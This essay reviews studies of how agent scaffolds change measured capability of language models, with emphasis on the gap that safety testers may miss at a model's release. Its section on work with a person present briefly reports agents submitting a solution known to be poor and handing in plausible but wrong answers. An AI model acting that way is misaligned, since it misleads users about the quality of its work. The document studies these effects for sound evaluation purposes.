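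In a side check close to a release-day test, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. On the 45 hardest tasks, it came within one task of its usual result. Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell also changed the result by no more than one task. With only 45 tasks, a comparison would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, but the check does suggest that a year of work on Claude Code added little to what Opus 5 could solve.

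This is very different from ARC-AGI-3, probably because the plain scaffold there gave the model less to work with. ARC Prize's standard scaffold had no tools and discarded the model's reasoning. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a shell and a full history of its actions. The repository stores the model's edits, and the model can run tests to check them. A plain coding scaffold therefore already has much of the memory and checking that builders had to add for the games. Without compaction, the history outgrew the context window in 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B, mostly on tasks that the model also failed in the other two scaffolds.

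### Private tasks and a split chosen afterwards

The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public, so a model may have learned some of them in training. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) avoided this by using both repairs from four private codebases and contest problems published after the models' training data ended. It compared each developer's own scaffold (the native scaffold) with deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with models from many companies. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted 80 tasks twice.

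| Model | Native | Neutral | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Neither native scaffold has a detectable advantage, but the intervals are too wide to rule out one of several points. The final 80 tasks are also unrepresentative of the full suite of 256, because Arjmandi ran the whole suite in both native scaffolds and included every task on which their results differed. Such tasks make up 30% of the final set, compared with 9% of the full suite.

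The Opus average combines two opposite results, which nearly cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. The native scaffold was 9.0 points behind on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. When Arjmandi shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks, a difference this large between the two groups was very rare (p = 0.003).

That figure is valid only for a comparison fixed in advance. Arjmandi's plan predicted that any native advantage would depend on the type of task, but it did not specify this division. Arjmandi chose it after seeing the results by group, and no record remains of how many others Arjmandi considered. With ten independent ways of dividing the tasks, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 3% instead of 0.3%. Correcting for multiple tests gave a p-value of 0.013 or 0.10, depending on which of the study's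 tests Arjmandi included.

The contest result also rests on only 19 problems, so the 23.7-point lead amounts to between four and five problems. GPT-5.5 does not support the pattern, since it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds and its repository scores were 1.6 points apart. A replication would need to define the two groups in advance and include many more contest problems. If the pattern held up, teams that mostly write short, self-contained programs would have a reason to prefer the native scaffold, and teams that maintain large codebases would have a reason to avoid it.

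### Similar scores at very different cost

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, using two models:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen; MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000; 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000; 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000; 1,547,000 |

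Each model's pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points across scaffolds, and the interval for the largest difference is 0 to 18 points. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two took similar numbers of turns.

The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's figure for Qwen is about 750 tokens per turn, which seems far too few for calls that should each include the instructions and the history so far, so Goose may have reported only part of its usage. Vats and Golev themselves list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. Arjmandi withdrew an earlier set of cost figures because the software had counted stored input twice for the neutral scaffold but not for the native ones.

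Better-supported cost differences are smaller, and either type of scaffold can cost more. Liu and Han found that for Opus 5.5 on the 45 hardest tasks, the most expensive of their three scaffolds cost 8% more than the cheapest. For GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, the most expensive scaffold was Claude Code, which cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. On longer jobs, the simple scaffold can cost more. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests large changes to big software systems, Opus 5 completed 14 tasks in Claude Code and 14 in mini-SWE-agent, but mini-SWE-agent took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

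Such differences can become differences in capability when the budget is tight. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes, a limit that Opus 4.8 reached in 32 of 160 runs in the neutral scaffold and only one in the native scaffold. In 11 of those 32 runs, the agent had already produced a correct fix. More time might have raised the neutral score further, while a stricter deadline would probably have favoured the native scaffold.

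### Where the very large spreads come from

Some reports describe effects several times larger than these. *Fryday #8* (Korolev, 2026) cites two. In one benchmark, GLM 5.1's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when its scaffold, OpenClaw, was given a fuller connection to the tasks. In a comparison of ten scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, scores ranged from 23.2% to 52.4% for GLM-5.2 and from 15.2% to 36.0% for the small model Gemma 4 26B-A4B.

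The first jump, from 19.3% to 71.2% in the current figures, comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026). Both results use OpenClaw, so they do not compare a plain scaffold with a rich one. With the bare connection, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a strictly formatted text file listing the lines to alter. A wrong line number or a missing line break could make the patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. With the full connection, the model edited the files directly and the test software produced the patch, which cut such failures to below 1.5%.

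At most 30.9% of the bare patches could be applied, so at least 62% of those that did apply were correct (19.3 / 30.9). The corresponding figure for the full connection is about 72%. Most of the 52-point increase therefore came from a formatting problem that a competent tester would notice and fix.

Zheng and colleagues also compared seven working scaffolds on 350 tasks, with three runs each. The scaffolds' scores did differ, and one family accounts for much of the difference. GenericAgent, a scaffold designed to save tokens, scored lowest with every model, and an automatically improved version of it always scored second lowest.

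| Model | Lowest and highest score | Spread | Spread without the two GenericAgent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9%, 73.1% | 10.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5%, 62.8% | 24.3 points | 10.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5%, 81.7% | 10.2 points | 5.6 points |

The weakest model varied most, and its spread is also the largest in log-odds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found the same with three scaffolds on 642 repaired tasks. GLM-5.3 varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3 by 1.7, while the weaker Inkling varied by 7.5. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored close to the maximum, which limits how far their scores could move. Two of the three scaffolds would not install in some test environments until the researchers repaired them. Without the repairs, the failed installations would have looked like a scaffold effect.

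With small models, the choice of scaffold can decide whether a model works at all. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) gives results for four of them on about 410 tasks. The number of tasks solved was:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenCode | DeepSeek's scaffold | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 2 | 59 | 20 | 39 | 66 |
| Nemotron | 89 | 79 | 14 | 34 | 14 |
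| Gemma | 94 | 49 | 57 | 61 | 66 |
| Qwen | 63 | 102 | 67 | 101 | 61 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss almost completely failed in mini-SWE-agent and did best in OpenAI's own Codex, while Nemotron did better in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex. A plain scaffold therefore doesn't always give a low estimate, but a tester who used only mini-SWE-agent would have concluded that gpt-oss could hardly program. Sometimes a model fails in a scaffold because it never produces a patch that can be graded. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a Qwen model and a Kimi model each made 180 attempts in Codex, and the Qwen model produced a gradable patch in 106 more attempts than the Kimi model.

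Length limits explain another part of the spread. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which suggests the limit caused at least part of the gap. Arjmandi also cites an experiment by Lewis in which shortening old tool results roughly doubled measured success under a tight context limit but had almost no effect under a generous one.

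These causes may also explain the results of the ten-scaffold comparison, but Korolev's figures are not enough to establish that. The comparison used an earlier version of SWE-bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 public tasks. Korolev also reports that the scaffold rankings for different models were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. With only ten scaffolds, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.66 to +0.60. If the rankings are unrelated, no single scaffold in the group generally brings out more capability than the others, and much depends on how well each model and scaffold fit together.

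### Where richer scaffolds did better

Some controlled comparisons do show larger gains for strong models. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond fixing reported problems, reports notable improvements when OpenAI and Anthropic models ran in their native scaffolds instead of mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much in their native scaffolds. The tasks require an agent to explore a large codebase before it starts, and the longer instructions in Codex and Claude Code may encourage this.

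Claude Code also gave every model its highest score in the scaffold test of *GameLogicBench* (2026), which covers the rules that run inside video games, but the other scaffolds were Codex and OpenCode, not plain ones. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found a clear advantage for Claude Code over OpenCode on one group of Linux tasks. The model solved ten of these tasks only in Claude Code and one only in OpenCode. On 20 Windows tasks, however, it solved five in Claude Code and six in OpenCode. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents train small models, found that native scaffolds mostly beat OpenCode but tied with it for Opus 4.5.

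A large reported gain can also depend on the choice of baseline. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) introduces a scaffold with several cooperating agents. The scaffold scored 18.5 points more than the older SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 3.6 points more than mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with MiniMax M2.5. The models and tasks also differed, so the baseline may not fully explain the gap.

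The gap between commercial and simple scaffolds was probably larger for earlier models. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its developer's scaffold. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the figures are 74.2% and 76.2%. The settings differed and the models come from different companies, but one would expect the gap to grow rather than shrink if tests with simple scaffolds understated newer models' capabilities more.

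Scaffolds with similar average scores might still let a model solve different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each score 100% on CORE-Bench, the benchmark of reproducing scientific results, if the best scaffold were chosen for each task. But choosing the best of three scaffolds also gives a model three attempts at each task. Liu and Han tested whether the differences between scaffolds were consistent, using two Qwen models. They looked at tasks where, in each of two runs, one scaffold in a pair succeeded and the other failed. The same scaffold succeeded both times on five tasks, and the successful scaffold changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce.

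On programming tasks with automatic checks, a strong model in a working plain scaffold usually scores at most a few points lower than it would in a commercial one. For Opus 5.5, the best estimate is that Claude Code adds about two points, and probably no more than four. The plain scaffold may need more time or money to reach its score, and the gap may be larger on tasks that require long exploration. Testers can guard against most of the larger errors by reading failed runs, raising the limits and trying a second scaffold.

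### Work with a person present

Automatic grading suits tasks that can be fully described at the start. In the main tests here, the agent received one written task and worked alone, and a program graded the result. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex differently, often checking on the work, answering questions and correcting the agent. METR gives this difference as a reason the products' advantages might not appear in its test.

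METR saw signs of the mismatch. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report offering to do more if the user wished, although there was no user. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A person might have told the first agent to continue and the second to start again. Such help would raise scores in a commercial scaffold, but it might raise scores in a plain one just as much. None of these tests compares the two with a person involved.

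How an agent fails also matters more in such work. In Vats and Golev's runs, agents in Goose tended to stop when they were stuck, while those in OpenHands more often handed in a plausible but wrong solution. Both count as failures in a pass rate, but a user can lose hours to a wrong solution if nobody notices the mistake. Hidden tests also don't measure whether a colleague can understand the new code, or whether the agent asked about an unclear request before acting on it. A scaffold could make a new model much more useful in these ways without helping it solve more benchmark tasks.

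## Comparisons across many tasks and models

Studies that vary both the model and the scaffold, on research questions, medical work and customer service, disagree about which matters more. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds accounted for more of the differences between agents than models did. In *MedicalHarness*, models accounted for nearly five times as much as scaffolds. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured and which models and scaffolds it included.

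### A hundredfold difference in price

Gundlach and colleagues analysed published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard rather than running agents themselves. The results covered 18 models and eight benchmarks, with tasks including web browsing, scientific programming and airline customer service. The leaderboard typically has a specialist scaffold for each benchmark and a generalist one, in which the model does everything by writing and running Python code.

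In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year as models improve, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Most switches had a much smaller effect. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis problems from scientific papers, the specialist scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and file reading, the specialist helped some models and hurt others. Two models picked at random had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both GAIA scaffolds.

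To compare models and scaffolds as explanations, Gundlach and colleagues used regression, which estimates how much of the variation in one quantity other quantities account for. They worked in steps:

1. Convert each accuracy into log-odds.
2. Predict it from the logarithm of the price and from the benchmark. These two account for about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519, where "adjusted" means that each extra factor carries a penalty).
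3. Add a separate term for each model and note how far the 52% rises.
4. Take the model terms out, add a term for each scaffold instead, and note the rise again.

The scaffold terms produced the larger rise. The benchmark has to be added first because most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, and an easy benchmark would otherwise make the scaffolds used on it look good.

Even with that correction, the method favours scaffolds. The regression fits one term per model across all eight benchmarks, but a scaffold that appears on only one benchmark gets a term fitted to that benchmark alone. If a model is good at science and bad at browsing, its single term can't capture the difference, which is then counted as unexplained variation rather than as an effect of the model.

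The results also depend heavily on the generalist scaffold, because it is the usual baseline. If it performs badly on a benchmark, any specialist will look excellent by comparison. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Finally, the regression holds price constant, so it measures value for money. A scaffold that halved the price without changing the accuracy would count as a large improvement, but it would make little difference to what an attacker with plenty of money could do.

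### Missing grades

Some of the generalist's poor results came from missing grades. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rechecked the leaderboard's records for the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. Agents in the generalist scaffold often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, so only 51% of their conversations were graded, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. In the specialist scaffold, 98% were graded.

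On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the generalist was 13 points behind. When Liu graded the missing conversations by the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed. Most of the improvement came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the generalist's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

The prices contained errors too. In 70 of the 134 runs that Liu could check, the leaderboard had counted every token twice, and some scaffolds were affected more than others. Double counting could easily create or hide a small price difference, but it can't account for a hundredfold one. The maintainers confirmed the errors and posted warnings in October 2026, but they had not recalculated the prices by early November. Gundlach and colleagues took their data from the public leaderboard, so their smaller price differences and their airline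 result need rechecking.

### The GAIA experiment

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* is a better-controlled comparison, because every model attempted the same questions in every scaffold. It covers 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts at each. The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, the same kind of single loop as METR's scaffold of that name.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one role writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third decides whether the answer is good enough or needs more work.
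- Planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a plan without any tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

The experiment's author, Jason Starace, registered four predictions before collecting data. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished. Most of the others failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the test software could not read. These 314 errors affected only Claude models, and only in the two planning scaffolds, so Starace analysed the results both with the errors counted as failures and with them left out. The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold:

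| Model | Level 1, errors as failures | Level 1, errors left out | Level 2, errors as failures | Level 2, errors left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points, at Level 2, where Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater. If the errors are counted as failures, the higher score falls to 70% and the gap to 14 points. The true gap probably lies in between. The error tended to occur in long runs, after compaction had removed web addresses from the history, and long runs are probably more common on hard questions. If so, leaving out the runs with errors would make the planning scaffolds look somewhat better than they are.

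The first prediction, that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1, came true for Haiku. The second, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, held within the Claude family at Level 1 when errors were excluded, with the gap shrinking from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. It failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all. Scaffold effects differed significantly between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction.

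The third prediction was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. The Level 2 part held for all three Claude models, which gained between 19 and 28 points with errors excluded. Gemini gained 6 points and GPT-5.5 gained 2, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. Planning did not help only Claude models, since Gemini gained 17 points from planner-then-executor. The last prediction, that planner-then-executor would have an advantage on questions with attached documents, failed, though only 16 questions had them.

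A difference in tools weakens the evidence against the second prediction. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the tools with that of the planning. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, which makes them the cleaner comparison. With errors counted as failures, switching from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor changed the Level 2 scores as follows:

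| Model | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +11 |

When the tools were the same, the weakest Claude model was by far the most sensitive of the three to the choice of scaffold, as predicted. Much of the 28-point gap for Opus could come from the search tool. Even so, the choice of scaffold mattered for Gemini, a strong model, and the scaffold that worked best for Gemini worked worst for Haiku. This interaction between model and scaffold doesn't depend on ReAct.

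Starace also switched off the models' private reasoning to save money. In ordinary use, a model that reasons before acting may already do some of the planning these scaffolds add, so the gaps could be smaller.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) has more data on whether stronger models are less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, from ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. The answer depends on how success is defined. When 80% of the credit for a task is enough, stronger models vary much less between scaffolds (the correlation between strength and variation is −0.73). When only full credit counts, there is no clear relationship (+0.16, indistinguishable from zero with ten models). One possible explanation is that strong models get most of a task right in any scaffold, but the last details still depend on the scaffold.

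### Fifteen customer-service tasks

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026) includes a small experiment on τ-bench with three models in four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points. Scaffolds accounted for 2.9% of the variance and models for 0.8%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the method of measurement matters more on this benchmark than the model.

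Each combination attempted only 15 tasks, once each, so a difference of 26.7 points is four tasks. If four equally good scaffolds each had a 50% chance of solving each task, the best and worst would differ by about four tasks through luck alone. The variance shares are no more reliable. With 180 results and no real differences, chance would give scaffolds an average share of up to 1.7% and models up to 1.1%. According to the paper, the noise is about as large as the spread, and none of the significance tests found a difference. The results justify a larger experiment, but they can't show that scaffolds matter more than models.

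### Why the shares of variance disagree

*MedicalHarness* has far more data. It tested five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each combination. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

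The choice of models strongly affects such figures, because switching between models that score similarly produces little variance. Among three of the five models, switching scaffolds on the patient-history questions produced 1.45 times as much variance as switching models. Among all five, the ratio was 0.64. Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 7.8 on coding tasks, but their models scored within five points of one another in each scaffold. Including one much weaker model would have made the ratio much smaller, even with the same scaffolds.

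*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, raises the same difficulty. Moving HY4 from one scaffold to another raised its score by 11.0 points, about twice as much as switching models did (5.1 to 6.0 points). One of those switches was between HY4 and its smaller version, HY4 Flash. Switching from a model two years older would presumably have raised the score much more.

Studies also differ in what their total variance includes. In *DeltaScience*, 52.3% of the variance came from some tasks being harder than others. *MedicalHarness* averages over tasks first, so its total excludes differences in task difficulty. IBM's Exgentic study reportedly attributes 28.2% of the variance to the model and 0.6% to the scaffold. That leaves over 70% for other causes, so the 28.2% can't be compared directly with the 58% in *MedicalHarness*.

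The scaffold can also have a large effect on one model even when its average share is small. In *MedicalHarness*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B completed none of the hospital web-browsing tasks in Codex and 26% of them in Claude Code. On the two kinds of task that require a written answer, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent submitted one. For one model, that rate differed by up to 54 points. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

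Scaffolds may matter very little on tasks that agents reliably finish. Liu and Han also ran one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 400 spreadsheet tasks and ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two of their three scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### The same average from different tasks

These figures are all averages over tasks, and an average can stay the same while results on individual tasks change. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, checked for this in nearly 30,000 attempts from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They could not tell whether models or scaffolds made the larger difference to overall scores, but they estimated an 84% probability that results on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model.

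An invented example with ten tasks and one model shows how this works:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| Scaffold B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |

Two scaffolds with the same total can still differ on individual tasks, and a comparison of totals will miss this. Suppose that task 8 is breaking into a well-defended network and the others are routine exercises. Testers who use only scaffold A will report that the model can't do task 8, and a user with scaffold B will find that it can. The release-day gap is then 100 points on the only task that matters for safety, even though the average gap is zero.

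If each mark in the table stands for a single attempt, luck could produce the same pattern, as it may have done in Liu and Han's coding tests. The model might solve tasks 5 to 8 about half the time in either scaffold. Hardy and colleagues' method gives some protection against this, because it looks for tasks on which one scaffold helps many models, which would rarely happen by luck. Faulty grading could still distort its results. In the airline test, one of their nine benchmarks, the missing grades turned passes into failures mostly on one type of task and only in one scaffold.

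The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the model failed task 8 through bad luck, more attempts in scaffold A will eventually show that the model can do it. If scaffold A lacks a tool that the task requires, more attempts won't help, and testers need another scaffold.

More tasks are no substitute for more scaffolds either. Hardy and colleagues measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1:

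> reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

Here M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance from models doing relatively better on some tasks than on others, S is the equivalent for scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the terms with t shrink towards zero, but S/s does not change. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Fixed pairs of a model and a scaffold are much easier to rank, with a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore rank the agents it tested very reliably but still be a poor guide to how the same models will rank in other scaffolds.

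Two such results on the benchmark CORE-Bench seem to conflict. Hardy and colleagues found that the ranking of models was more consistent across scaffolds there than on any other benchmark (0.852). Gundlach and colleagues found that the ranking in Claude Code was partly the reverse of the ranking in the specialist scaffold. Both findings can be true, because the Claude Code results come from Claude models, which are fairly close in ability, while Hardy and colleagues combined 34 models and three scaffolds.

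### Which figure bears on release day

A second invented example has five models in two scaffolds:

| Model | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| B | 35% | 33% | −2 |
| C | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| D | 65% | 63% | −2 |
| E | 70% | 95% | +25 |

The model accounts for 94% of the variance here, the scaffold for 1% and the interaction between them for 5%. The rich scaffold raises scores by 5 points on average and by 25 at most. All of these figures accurately describe the same results, so a paper could correctly report any of them as its main finding.

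If E is the new model and its testers used only the plain scaffold, the release-day gap is 25 points, which they could not have foreseen from either the 1% or the 5-point average. If D is the new model, the gap is zero, because users can't do better than the testers' plain scaffold. The relevant gain is the upcoming model's gain on the tasks that a safety decision depends on. The largest gap in a study, if it is not just luck, shows that a gain of that size is possible, but not that the next model will have one.

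The largest gap is also usually between the worst scaffold and the best, whereas the release-day gap is measured from the best one the testers tried. The GAIA experiment's ReAct scaffold was the default agent in a public collection of tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source test software. On Level 2, testers who ran Opus 4.7 only in ReAct would have scored it 14 to 28 points lower than it scored in planner-actor-rater. If they had also tried planner-then-executor, the shortfall would have been one to four points.

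## How scaffolds adapt to new models or hold them back

A ready-made scaffold can bring out more of a new model's ability on release day only if software tuned for older models also suits the new one. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect it to fit poorly. They argue that a good scaffold is specific to its model because models behave differently, and that tuning scaffolds by hand becomes less practical as models multiply and change quickly. If they are right, most of the benefit from scaffolds should come after release day, once scaffolds have been adapted to the new model. But some parts of a scaffold depend much less on the model than others.

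### From the first swap to a tuned scaffold

When a new model is swapped into a scaffold, the first faults are often mechanical, such as tool calls in a different format or replies longer than the scaffold allows. An engineer can usually find them by reading a few failed runs.

Mismatches in working style are harder to spot. Scaffold builders find them by running the old and new models on the same tasks and reading the runs in which the new model did worse. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, worked in smaller steps and so ran into XBOW's limit on calls.

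Other failures come from the scaffold and may persist when the model is replaced. Vats and Golev found that each of their three scaffolds had its own typical failures, which recurred with both models they tested. Agents in OpenCode, for instance, tended to get stuck in idle loops and run out of time. The two models were roughly similar in strength, so a much better model might still avoid these failures.

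The builders then delete or retune parts, preferably one at a time. If they changed the planning step and the instructions together, for example, they couldn't tell which change mattered. This work takes weeks at Cursor.

Finally, they measure again, but chance can easily look like progress. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, ran one unchanged scaffold ten times on the same 20 games from ARC-AGI-3. The scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 6. A team that deletes a part and gains 3 points on one such run has little evidence that the deletion helped. Scores vary less on benchmarks with hundreds of tasks.

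Retuning adds to the later gain, though a one-line repair to the connection could reasonably count towards the release-day gap.

### Parts that last and parts that become limits

A part of a scaffold tends to last if it gives the model something that ability alone can't supply. Even a very capable model can't read a private database without a connection to it. A model may be good at predicting whether a program will work, but running the program shows whether it does. Tools and automatic checks therefore remain useful with new models, and so does stored knowledge of a task, such as a note that one company's tests fail unless a certain server is running.

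Parts of a scaffold hold a new model back when they were added to make a decision that an older model made badly. Suppose a team's old model kept editing files before it understood them, so the team added an instruction to read every related file first. A newer model that already reads enough will probably follow the instruction and fill its context window with files it doesn't need.

Splitting a job into fixed pieces can do more damage. In a hypothetical example, an old model completes a long job 45% of the time in one context, and a new model completes it 90% of the time. A scaffold splits the job into five pieces, and the old model completes each piece 95% of the time, compared with 99% for the new model. Each of the four handovers between pieces has a 5% chance of losing a vital detail.

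| | Whole job in one context | Five pieces with four handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45% | 0.95⁵ × 0.95⁴ = 63% |
| New model | 90% | 0.99⁵ × 0.95⁴ = 77% |

The split raised the old model's score by 18 points but lowers the new model's by 13. The handovers cap any model's score at 81%, and the only remedy is to remove or loosen the split.

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Wang (2026) kept the basic loop fixed and varied planning, tools and context management to test how much each contributes for different models. The study covered four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, in 176 matched settings. Planning made weaker models more accurate. For stronger models it hardly changed accuracy but saved money, apparently because it changed when runs stopped.

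Ready-made tools helped models that were poor at writing shell commands, while models that were good at it worked effectively with the shell alone, at much lower cost. A specialised file editor can therefore be useful for one model and unnecessary for the next, but the scaffold must still provide access to the files.

Context management helped more as Wang reduced the space for the history, mostly by preventing runs from failing when the history no longer fitted. A more elaborate version let models recover material that the scaffold had dropped, but they rarely did so and were no more accurate. The old compaction settings may therefore matter less for a new model with a larger context window on the same tasks, though they would matter again on longer ones.

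### When a scaffold keeps growing

Builders also add parts over time, so a new model may be put into a scaffold that already has hundreds of tools. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested how adding parts affects an agent when the model stays the same. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of office workflows and one of varied computer work, and released tools, skills (written procedures the agent can look up) or specialist helpers in three to six stages, starting with the most commonly needed. At every stage, a fresh agent attempted the new tasks and all the earlier ones. Everything the earlier tasks required was still available, among a growing number of alternatives.

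Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% with more tools, by 13.8% with more skills and by 46.4% with more helpers. Ke and colleagues call this harness-induced forgetting, because the model itself had not changed. The figures are probably relative drops, which makes the largest one look worse than it is. Codex solved fewer than one task in ten in the tests with helpers, so losing half of its successes would mean losing only a few tasks. The figure for skills may not be typical either, because the paper's detailed results section describes forgetting with skills as mild and substantially less than with tools.

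A large collection of tools also helped. GPT-5 completed 30.2% of the office tasks with the full collection and 26.0% with only the tools each task was known to require, so some of the supposedly unnecessary tools must have been useful. However, it used nearly three times as many tokens with the full collection. The success rate on the office tasks was 18.9% with or without extra skills.

The more relevant finding for release day is that models differed widely in how often they used the skills. Agents running GPT-5 used almost none of them. When Ke and colleagues supplied only the relevant skills, GPT-5.5 in Codex used 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code used 15%. A library that one model doesn't use could therefore become useful as soon as a company switches to the next model, without anyone editing it, and a test with the old model would not have revealed this. However, the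 figures measure only how often models used the skills, not whether the skills improved results.

### Training a model inside its scaffold

A developer can also change the model to fit the scaffold. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times inside a scaffold, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Over many tasks, the model can learn to do things that once had to be built into a scaffold, such as making a plan, running the tests after an edit, or writing down its progress before the context window fills. It can also learn details specific to that scaffold, including its tool names and the exact format for changing a file.

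In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) argues that models keep taking over the scaffold's functions in this way, and that engineers then delete those functions from the scaffold. For example, the ReAct loop began in October 2022 as a prompting technique, but reasoning models, which appeared about two years later, no longer need a prompt to reason. McAteer adds that Anthropic's engineers designed Claude Code for the abilities of the next model rather than the current one, which would help explain why an older scaffold can suit a newer model.

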